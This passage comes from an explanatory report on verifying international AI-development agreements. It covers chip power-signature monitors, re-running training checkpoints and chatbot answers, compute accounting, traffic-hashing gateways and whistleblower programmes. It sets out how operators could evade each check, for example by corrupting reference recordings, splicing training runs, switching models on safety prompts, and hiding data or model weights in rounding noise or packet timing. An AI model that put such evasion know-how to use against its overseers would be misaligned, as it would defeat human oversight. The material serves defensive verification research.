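| All three activities | Text generation and idle time | One alarm in 8.35 hours | All 188 detected |
| Text generation only | Text generation only | In alarm 99.97% of the time | 164 of 188 began with an alarm already on |
| Text generation only | Text generation and idle time | No alarms | All 188 missed |

The monitor in the second row is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong with it. The monitor in the last row is more dangerous because it appears to work perfectly. Its model has never learned what idle windows look like, so it gives them high scores. Half of the windows used to set the threshold are idle, which raises the 95% quantile to 0.786. Training scores below that, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

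A verifier could easily make this mistake while trying to fix the other one. If idle chips caused constant alarms, adding idle recordings to the threshold set would stop the alarms, but it would also disable the monitor unless the verifier trained the model on idle recordings too.

If a monitor raises no flags, the verifier can check that it works by having the operator run some training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the disabled one flagged 0.17%. A signature check therefore needs examples of training for testing, even if it doesn't need them for building. One successful test isn't conclusive, since other hidden work may resemble the declared work more closely than ordinary training does. Kimpson recommends testing with work that resembles the declared work as closely as the activity the verifier is worried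 about does.

An operator could also corrupt the recordings deliberately, so inspectors have to watch them being made under conditions that rule out hidden work. Kimpson points to a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Inspectors can compare a warhead with a template taken from one they believe to be genuine, but the hard part is proving that the warhead used for the template was genuine.

### One alarm in 8.8 hours, on 10,000 chips

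If each of the 10,000 chips in the invented data centre raised an alarm every 8.8 hours on average, and the alarms were independent, the verifier would get about 1,100 an hour, too many for any inspectorate to visit the site for each one.

That estimate is based on a single event, which occurred while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for about 95% of the 8.8 hours, whereas a busy data centre tries to keep its chips working. Kimpson monitored only 0.475 hours of declared text generation on the test day. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but this is weak evidence of a low rate. When no events occur, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about three divided by the observation time, or 6.3 alarms an hour here. For 10,000 chips generating text, the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 63,000 alarms an hour.

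Much longer recordings would narrow the range. To show with the same confidence that 10,000 chips would together raise at most one false alarm an hour, a verifier would need about 30,000 chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. Collecting that much would take about three and a half years on one chip, or three hours on all 10,000.

A verifier could also ignore isolated alarms. Large training runs occupy many chips at once, while independent false alarms are scattered. If 1,100 alarms occurred each hour and each lasted ten seconds, about three chips would be in alarm at any moment. A rule that called for an inquiry only when 100 chips were in alarm together would filter these out and could still catch a run on 1,000 chips. Nobody has tested such a rule, and it would fail if false alarms came in clusters. For example, a software update that reached every server on the same night could put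 thousands of chips in alarm at once.

### How finely to declare, and how often to record again

Scher and Thiergart's example of a declared workload is running Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on a cluster of 128 H100s. They are unsure whether the same model on 16 H100s would need its own recording. They expect the number of recordings to stay manageable, because most chips that run inference will probably serve a few popular models.

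Kimpson's results show that "chatbot" is too broad a description for this check. When he left prompt reading out of the training recordings, the check flagged all of it, because reading prompts and generating text load the chip differently. But the verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each activity. A model trained on all three activities flagged only one of 170 prompt-reading windows, although those windows were in its training data.

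Detailed declarations take time to record. Kimpson used about 43 minutes of text generation over three runs. If an operator served 20 models, and each model needed that much recording for reading prompts and again for generating text, the recordings would take about 28 hours per chip. Nobody has measured how the required recording time grows as declarations become more detailed.

Each addition may also make the check more permissive, because the model learns to accept a wider range of readings. The margin in the experiment was small. The lowest score in the hidden training run that most resembled declared work was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson estimates that other recordings of the same declared work could have put the threshold anywhere from 0.545 to 0.641.

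Permitted training is probably the hardest workload to add. If an agreement lets the company fine-tune small models and the verifier records that work, the check may also accept a forbidden run that looks like the permitted work in each window but lasts longer. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor trained on data from some full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, stopped flagging a separate run of the same kind. The check is therefore better suited to chips that are not supposed to do any training. On other chips, the verifier would have to establish how much training took place.

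Recordings also go out of date, because a chip's readings can drift even if its work stays the same. Over five days in Kimpson's experiment, text generation was stable, and the check flagged only five of 850 windows, each the first of a run. Idle time varied more, and the check flagged 0.1% of windows one day and 9% the next. With a much smaller reference, built from about four minutes of a single run, the check flagged 29% of text generation from other days. Kimpson advises verifiers to record over several sessions. Time of day may also matter. Baker and colleagues note that Meta saw training speed vary by 1–2% over the day when it trained Llama 3. Five days is too short to show the effects of seasons or ageing hardware.

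The operator may also change the workload, and inspectors would then need access to the code again. A company that changed its serving software every month might need monthly visits, or have to delay improvements until inspectors could come. It would have a reason to announce such changes, because an unannounced one could set off alarms across the site. A new version of the chatbot with the same design might not need new recordings, but then the check could not detect an unapproved version with that design.

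### From one chip to a data centre

The model in the experiment was about 600 times smaller than one with 100 billion weights, and it fitted easily on one chip. Large models run on several linked chips, which could produce patterns of current that aren't in Kimpson's recordings. He also recorded text generation and prompt reading separately, whereas a chatbot's chips may switch between them as users come and go. The false-alarm rate for prompt reading is unknown because the test day didn't include any.

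Some of the results may depend on the measuring equipment. Kimpson's probe missed the current that the chip draws through its server slot. His recorder also had no filter to remove very fast fluctuations, which can then appear in the data as slower ones. This effect was tiny during training, but during idle time, which largely determined the threshold, it could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal.

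It is also unclear whether recordings from one chip would work for another of the same model. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 of Meta's data-centre chips. The time varied between chips by 1.6% to 14%, depending on the type of chip and the calculation. On one typical chip, the time varied by 1% to 6.5% over 1,000 repetitions of the same calculation. Nobody has shown how large a difference in speed would trigger a signature check.

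Other measurements suggest that many of the differences between chips are lasting. *GEM* (2026) reports that the slowest and fastest chips in a server stayed the same when researchers changed the batch size. *PACER* (2026) cites earlier work that found consistent speed differences between chips but very little change over time on any one chip. Lasting differences would favour recording on the monitored chip itself, because a recording from the verifier's own hardware would not include that chip's peculiarities.

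But recording every chip would take a lot of chip time. Kimpson's complete set of declared work took about 1.4 hours, so 10,000 chips would need roughly 14,000 chip-hours for one small model. With a probe on each chip, the site could finish in an afternoon, but only if inspectors could be sure what all 10,000 chips were running. A single meter at the site's input would need only one set of recordings.

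Researchers could find out how many recordings a verifier needs by running the same chatbot on a few hundred chips and testing each chip against recordings from the others. If the false-alarm rate stayed low, inspectors could record only a small sample of a data centre's chips. If it rose sharply, they would have to record every chip and make new recordings whenever the operator replaced one.

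## Checking declared work by re-running it and accounting for compute

A signature check would probably miss an operator who replaced the approved chatbot with a fine-tuned copy. To tell the two models apart, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips calculated. It can re-run a small part of the declared work and compare the results. It can also add up all the declared work and check whether the total accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. Researchers have designed ways to do both, but most have not been tested at the scale of a real data centre.

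### Repeating parts of a training run

Many of these designs build on Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It adapts proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a disputed model. In Shavit's version, the check has four steps:

1. During training, the developer keeps the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, the random seed and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It sends the verifier hashes of these records, so it cannot change them later.
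2. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors collect these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a training record that leads to each one.
3. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
4. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

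The two results will rarely be identical, because small rounding differences build up during training. The verifier therefore accepts the segment if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the declared checkpoint, W′ is the repeated one, the bars measure the distance between them, and ε is the largest difference that honest noise should cause. Starting each test from a declared checkpoint keeps the noise small, since it has only one segment in which to grow.

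Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100, which gives 1,000 segments. If 100 segments were false, a verifier who repeated 30 at random would have about a 96% chance of including at least one, using 3% of the original computation. But a cheater could join the first half of one run to the second half of another, leaving only one false segment, at the join. Repeating 30 segments would then have only a 3% chance of finding it. To catch such joins, Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

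A successful repetition shows that the declared records lead to the declared weights, but not that the developer actually produced the weights that way. A developer could divide a long run into many short ones and pass off the weights from each run as a fresh starting point for the next. Shavit would prevent this by requiring all starting weights to come from a known random-number generator. A developer could also write training code that ignores the data and copies in weights calculated earlier. Baker and colleagues would check that the code has the structure of ordinary training, and would replace the developer's backward pass with one known to be correct.

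Other defences include putting the training data in a random order, which defeats fakes that need a carefully arranged sequence. This does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. Baker and colleagues describe the experimental tests of these defences as limited, and think it is unclear which combination would rule out all fakes. Shavit also has no provably secure method. The developer knows the true record and might spend more computing power on a fake than it spent on the original training. But the developer has to commit to its records without knowing all the tests they will face, which helps the verifier.

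Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine roughly 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations anywhere. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The number of chips to examine rises in proportion to the total stock, and roughly tenfold if the limit falls to the draft treaty's 10^24 operations. Shavit also assumed that the chips' logs are accurate.

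### Repeating a chatbot's answers

Inference is easier to sample because each answer is a separate piece of work. The operator of the hypothetical data centre would record users' prompts, the chatbot's answers and the settings used. The verifier would pick records at random, run their prompts through the approved model and compare the answers. A secretly fine-tuned copy would normally give different answers. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could write code that switches to a safer model whenever a prompt concerns safety, so the verifier has to check the code as well.

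A re-run may also fail to reproduce an answer that the operator reported honestly. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, and the verifier can repeat those picks only if the operator saved the random seed. In some models, the part of the network that handles a prompt depends on the other prompts in the same batch, so the verifier has to re-run the whole batch.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but they may add numbers in a different order each time. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

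Baker and colleagues think inference can feasibly be repeated exactly, for example by converting the weights to whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast systems already repeat inference to the last bit if the hardware, programs and batch sizes stay the same. They also cite software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in 2026, which removes the dependence on batches with supposedly little loss of speed. To repeat the inference exactly, the verifier would need the same hardware as the operator or software that imitates it exactly.

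The alternative is to tolerate small differences, but then an operator can use them to hide information in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining capacity for hidden information at about 0.1 bits per token for one method. If the 10,000 chips in the invented data centre each produced 2,000 tokens a second, their answers could carry 2 megabits of hidden information a second. An operator who controlled all the answers could smuggle out a model of 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, in just over nine days.

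### Adding up the computation

Re-running declared work doesn't show whether the same chips also did other work. The verifier can check for this through compute accounting, which involves estimating how much computation the chips performed, subtracting the work it has checked, and judging whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

Shavit uses a speed of 10^15 operations per second for an H100. At that speed, 10,000 chips could perform at most

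10,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP

in 90 days, since a day has 86,400 seconds. Chips never reach their peak for long. At 40% utilisation, the total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chatbot has 100 billion weights and needs 200 billion operations per token, this corresponds to 2,000 tokens a second on each chip.

If the verifier knows the utilisation only to within 5 percentage points, the chips may have run at 45%, and the extra 5 points would amount to about 3.9 × 10^24 unexplained FLOP. That is nearly four times the draft treaty's limit on a training run, but only 4% of New York's reporting threshold. To keep the unexplained amount below 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need to know the utilisation to within about 1.3 points. Over a full year, the margin would have to be about 0.3 points, because the unexplained amount grows with time.

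Baker and colleagues outline three ways to narrow the gap. One is to count the hours that chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter for each server, and compare the total with the hours the declared work should have taken. Estimating the expected hours requires a workload model, which predicts the best utilisation a particular AI model can reach on particular hardware. In the example, the chips were active for 21.6 million chip-hours. If the workload model predicts at most 45% utilisation, the declared tokens account for only 19.2 million of those hours. The missing 2.4 million could occupy 1,111 chips for the whole 90 days.

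An honest operator with inefficient software would have the same shortfall. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators reach the expected efficiency. The verifier could also lower its estimate, but that would leave more room for hidden work. Better workload models would help, but utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and Baker and colleagues expect that significant uncertainty may remain.

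A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, how much data moves to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature, so the same reading could fit several workloads. Suppose one server can perform 100 units of work on task A or 200 on task B, while another can perform 200 on A or 100 on B. If the verifier cannot distinguish the tasks by their power readings, the operator could claim to run the 100-unit task on each server but run the 200-unit task on both, doing twice the work it declared. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require operators to declare a reasonably efficient division of work between servers.

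Training is further complicated because chips often recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total from 6N to 8N operations per token. An operator could falsely claim to be doing this and use the extra 2N operations, a quarter of the total, for something else. The strictest rule would forbid recalculation, but it would slow honest training. Inference doesn't normally involve recalculation.

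The remaining method counts only chip-hours whose readings match the signature of a declared workload that the verifier has checked. It can support the workload model because an operator who secretly found a faster way to run the chatbot might also change the chatbot's signature. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether an operator could do the declared work in fewer hours without changing the signature.

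Finer measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but measuring each chip precisely might require redesigning servers to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

All three methods also rely on re-running, because an operator can hide extra work by overstating what it declares. To cover 3.9 × 10^24 hidden operations, about one-eighth of the 3.1 × 10^25 declared operations would have to be false. If all answers were about the same length, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include a false one. But an operator could calculate an answer once and declare it ten times, and each copy would pass when the verifier re-ran it. Baker and colleagues would therefore look for duplicates and allow only a few.

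Accounting for compute, in turn, helps re-running catch cheating because it limits the computing power a cheater has for producing fakes. This protection fails if the cheater can prepare them on an undeclared cluster.

### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

The operator could also invent records afterwards unless something fixed them at the time. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway device that would fix them by hashing all the data that enter and leave. Data arrive encrypted, so the device would sit just after the point where the operator decrypts them. The verifier would receive only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the operator a copy of the signal sent to the verifier, so the operator could confirm that it contained nothing else.

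When the verifier later chose a hash to check, a secure facility would hash the operator's stored prompts and answers again. If the hashes matched, these were the data that had passed through the gateway. The facility would then run the declared model on the prompts and check whether it produced the recorded answers. An operator that had sent out the weights of a secret model would have no innocent data that matched the hash.

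The gateway also has to block less obvious messages. An operator could encode information in the technical fields attached to each packet of data, or in the gaps between packets. The gateway would overwrite the fields with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and release the packets on a fixed schedule. The operator could still send a message by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about one kilobit a day, or roughly 125 characters, in a cluster of 200,000 chips.

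That is far too little for a model's weights, but it could be enough for a short answer from a forbidden model. Someone also has to prevent staff from carrying a disk out of the building. Devices between the servers would capture more of the work, but they would also have to handle far more data. Baker and colleagues calculate that traffic of 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so each device would have to store only samples or analyse the data immediately. They say that confirming from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

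### Declared work that isn't AI

Suppose the operator declares that 1,000 of its chips are running a climate simulation. If the verifier exempts those chips from monitoring, they become an obvious place to hide training. Shavit accepts that some chips may need an exemption until there is a reliable way to recognise large-scale training, and limits the system's guarantee to the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor.

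Baker and colleagues offer several alternatives. The operator could move the simulation to ordinary processors, or do the same job with a neural network and have the verifier check it as AI work. Otherwise, the verifier could repeat the simulation between two saved states, as it would repeat training between two checkpoints. If the chips were analysing thousands of possible drugs, the verifier could repeat the analysis for a random few. It wouldn't have to repeat cryptocurrency mining, because anyone can quickly check the result.

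The verifier could also inspect the code to confirm that it does not train a model. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show it to the verifier. An implausible purpose would be a reason to look more closely. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

### Asking the people who do the work

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and rely on how hard it is to keep a large group of people silent. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors developers listed for well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Interviews might reveal a violation through inconsistent answers even if nobody chooses to report it.

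An employee whose government is watching may have no safe way to send the verifier a message. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all relevant staff regularly visit a building that the verifier protects. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Rewards could encourage people to report, and the verifier could discourage false accusations by paying only for reports it confirmed independently.

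If 50 people know about a forbidden run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If the organisers need only ten people, that chance falls to 18%, and it could be lower still if they choose the most loyal. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a violation may need fewer people.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblowing and interviews as likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Harack and colleagues consider such methods quick to set up but less suitable as the sole basis of an agreement. Whistleblowing and interviews may be most useful alongside technical checks, because an operator who tampers with a sensor or fakes a training record needs specialists to do it, and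 any of them could reveal it.

### Keeping the records secret

Re-running declared work requires a company's most sensitive records. Even keeping users' conversations creates a risk, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to retain them. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, or storing only a random sample. Large customers could hold their own records. Storage would cost only about 0.01% as much as running the model.

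The parties could use Confidential Computing to let a verifier test the records without seeing them. It keeps data encrypted outside an approved program, and the chip would sign a statement of which program ran. Some leading AI chips already have these features, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024. A chip's owner has unlimited time to attack it, and the verifier may not trust the chip's manufacturer. Many hardware flaws also cannot be repaired after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

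A jointly secured cluster lets the verifier test declared work without relying on the operator's chips for data about their own activity. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The operator loads its records, the verifier runs the tests, and only an agreed result, such as a pass or a fail, comes out. The cluster could be small, since repeating 1% of the work of 10,000 chips would take about 100 similar chips.

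This arrangement has weaknesses too. Information could leak through wires, radio waves or a bribed employee. To repeat calculations exactly, the verifier may need the same type of chip as the operator, and the manufacturer could have hidden a fault that makes false records pass. Imitating the chip in software would avoid that risk, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this could cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

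### What five years of work might achieve

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. They describe two routes, one using the Confidential Computing features of existing chips and the other using new network hardware that hashes traffic. Both need a neutral data centre for the tests and continuous monitoring of all the hardware involved. Harack and colleagues think specialists might build and install separate verification devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new security features inside AI chips would take years to spread.

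The forecast is an expert judgement based on designs, and it assumes that governments want the system enough to build it. Baker and colleagues also think states could eventually verify such rules, but their view is not fully independent, because Miles Brundage contributed to both reports. Until such a system is ready, Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes, such as voluntary commitments by companies, and having outside experts try to defeat the proposed methods.

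Parts of the technology already exist. Baker and colleagues mention open-source software that produces a limited form of signed certificate showing how a model was made. Cankaya and colleagues had not tested their gateway in hardware when they published the design. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, using one server to run a model, one gateway and one server for the checks. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet fields at the speed of such a link, but they designed it for a single owner who trusted the device.
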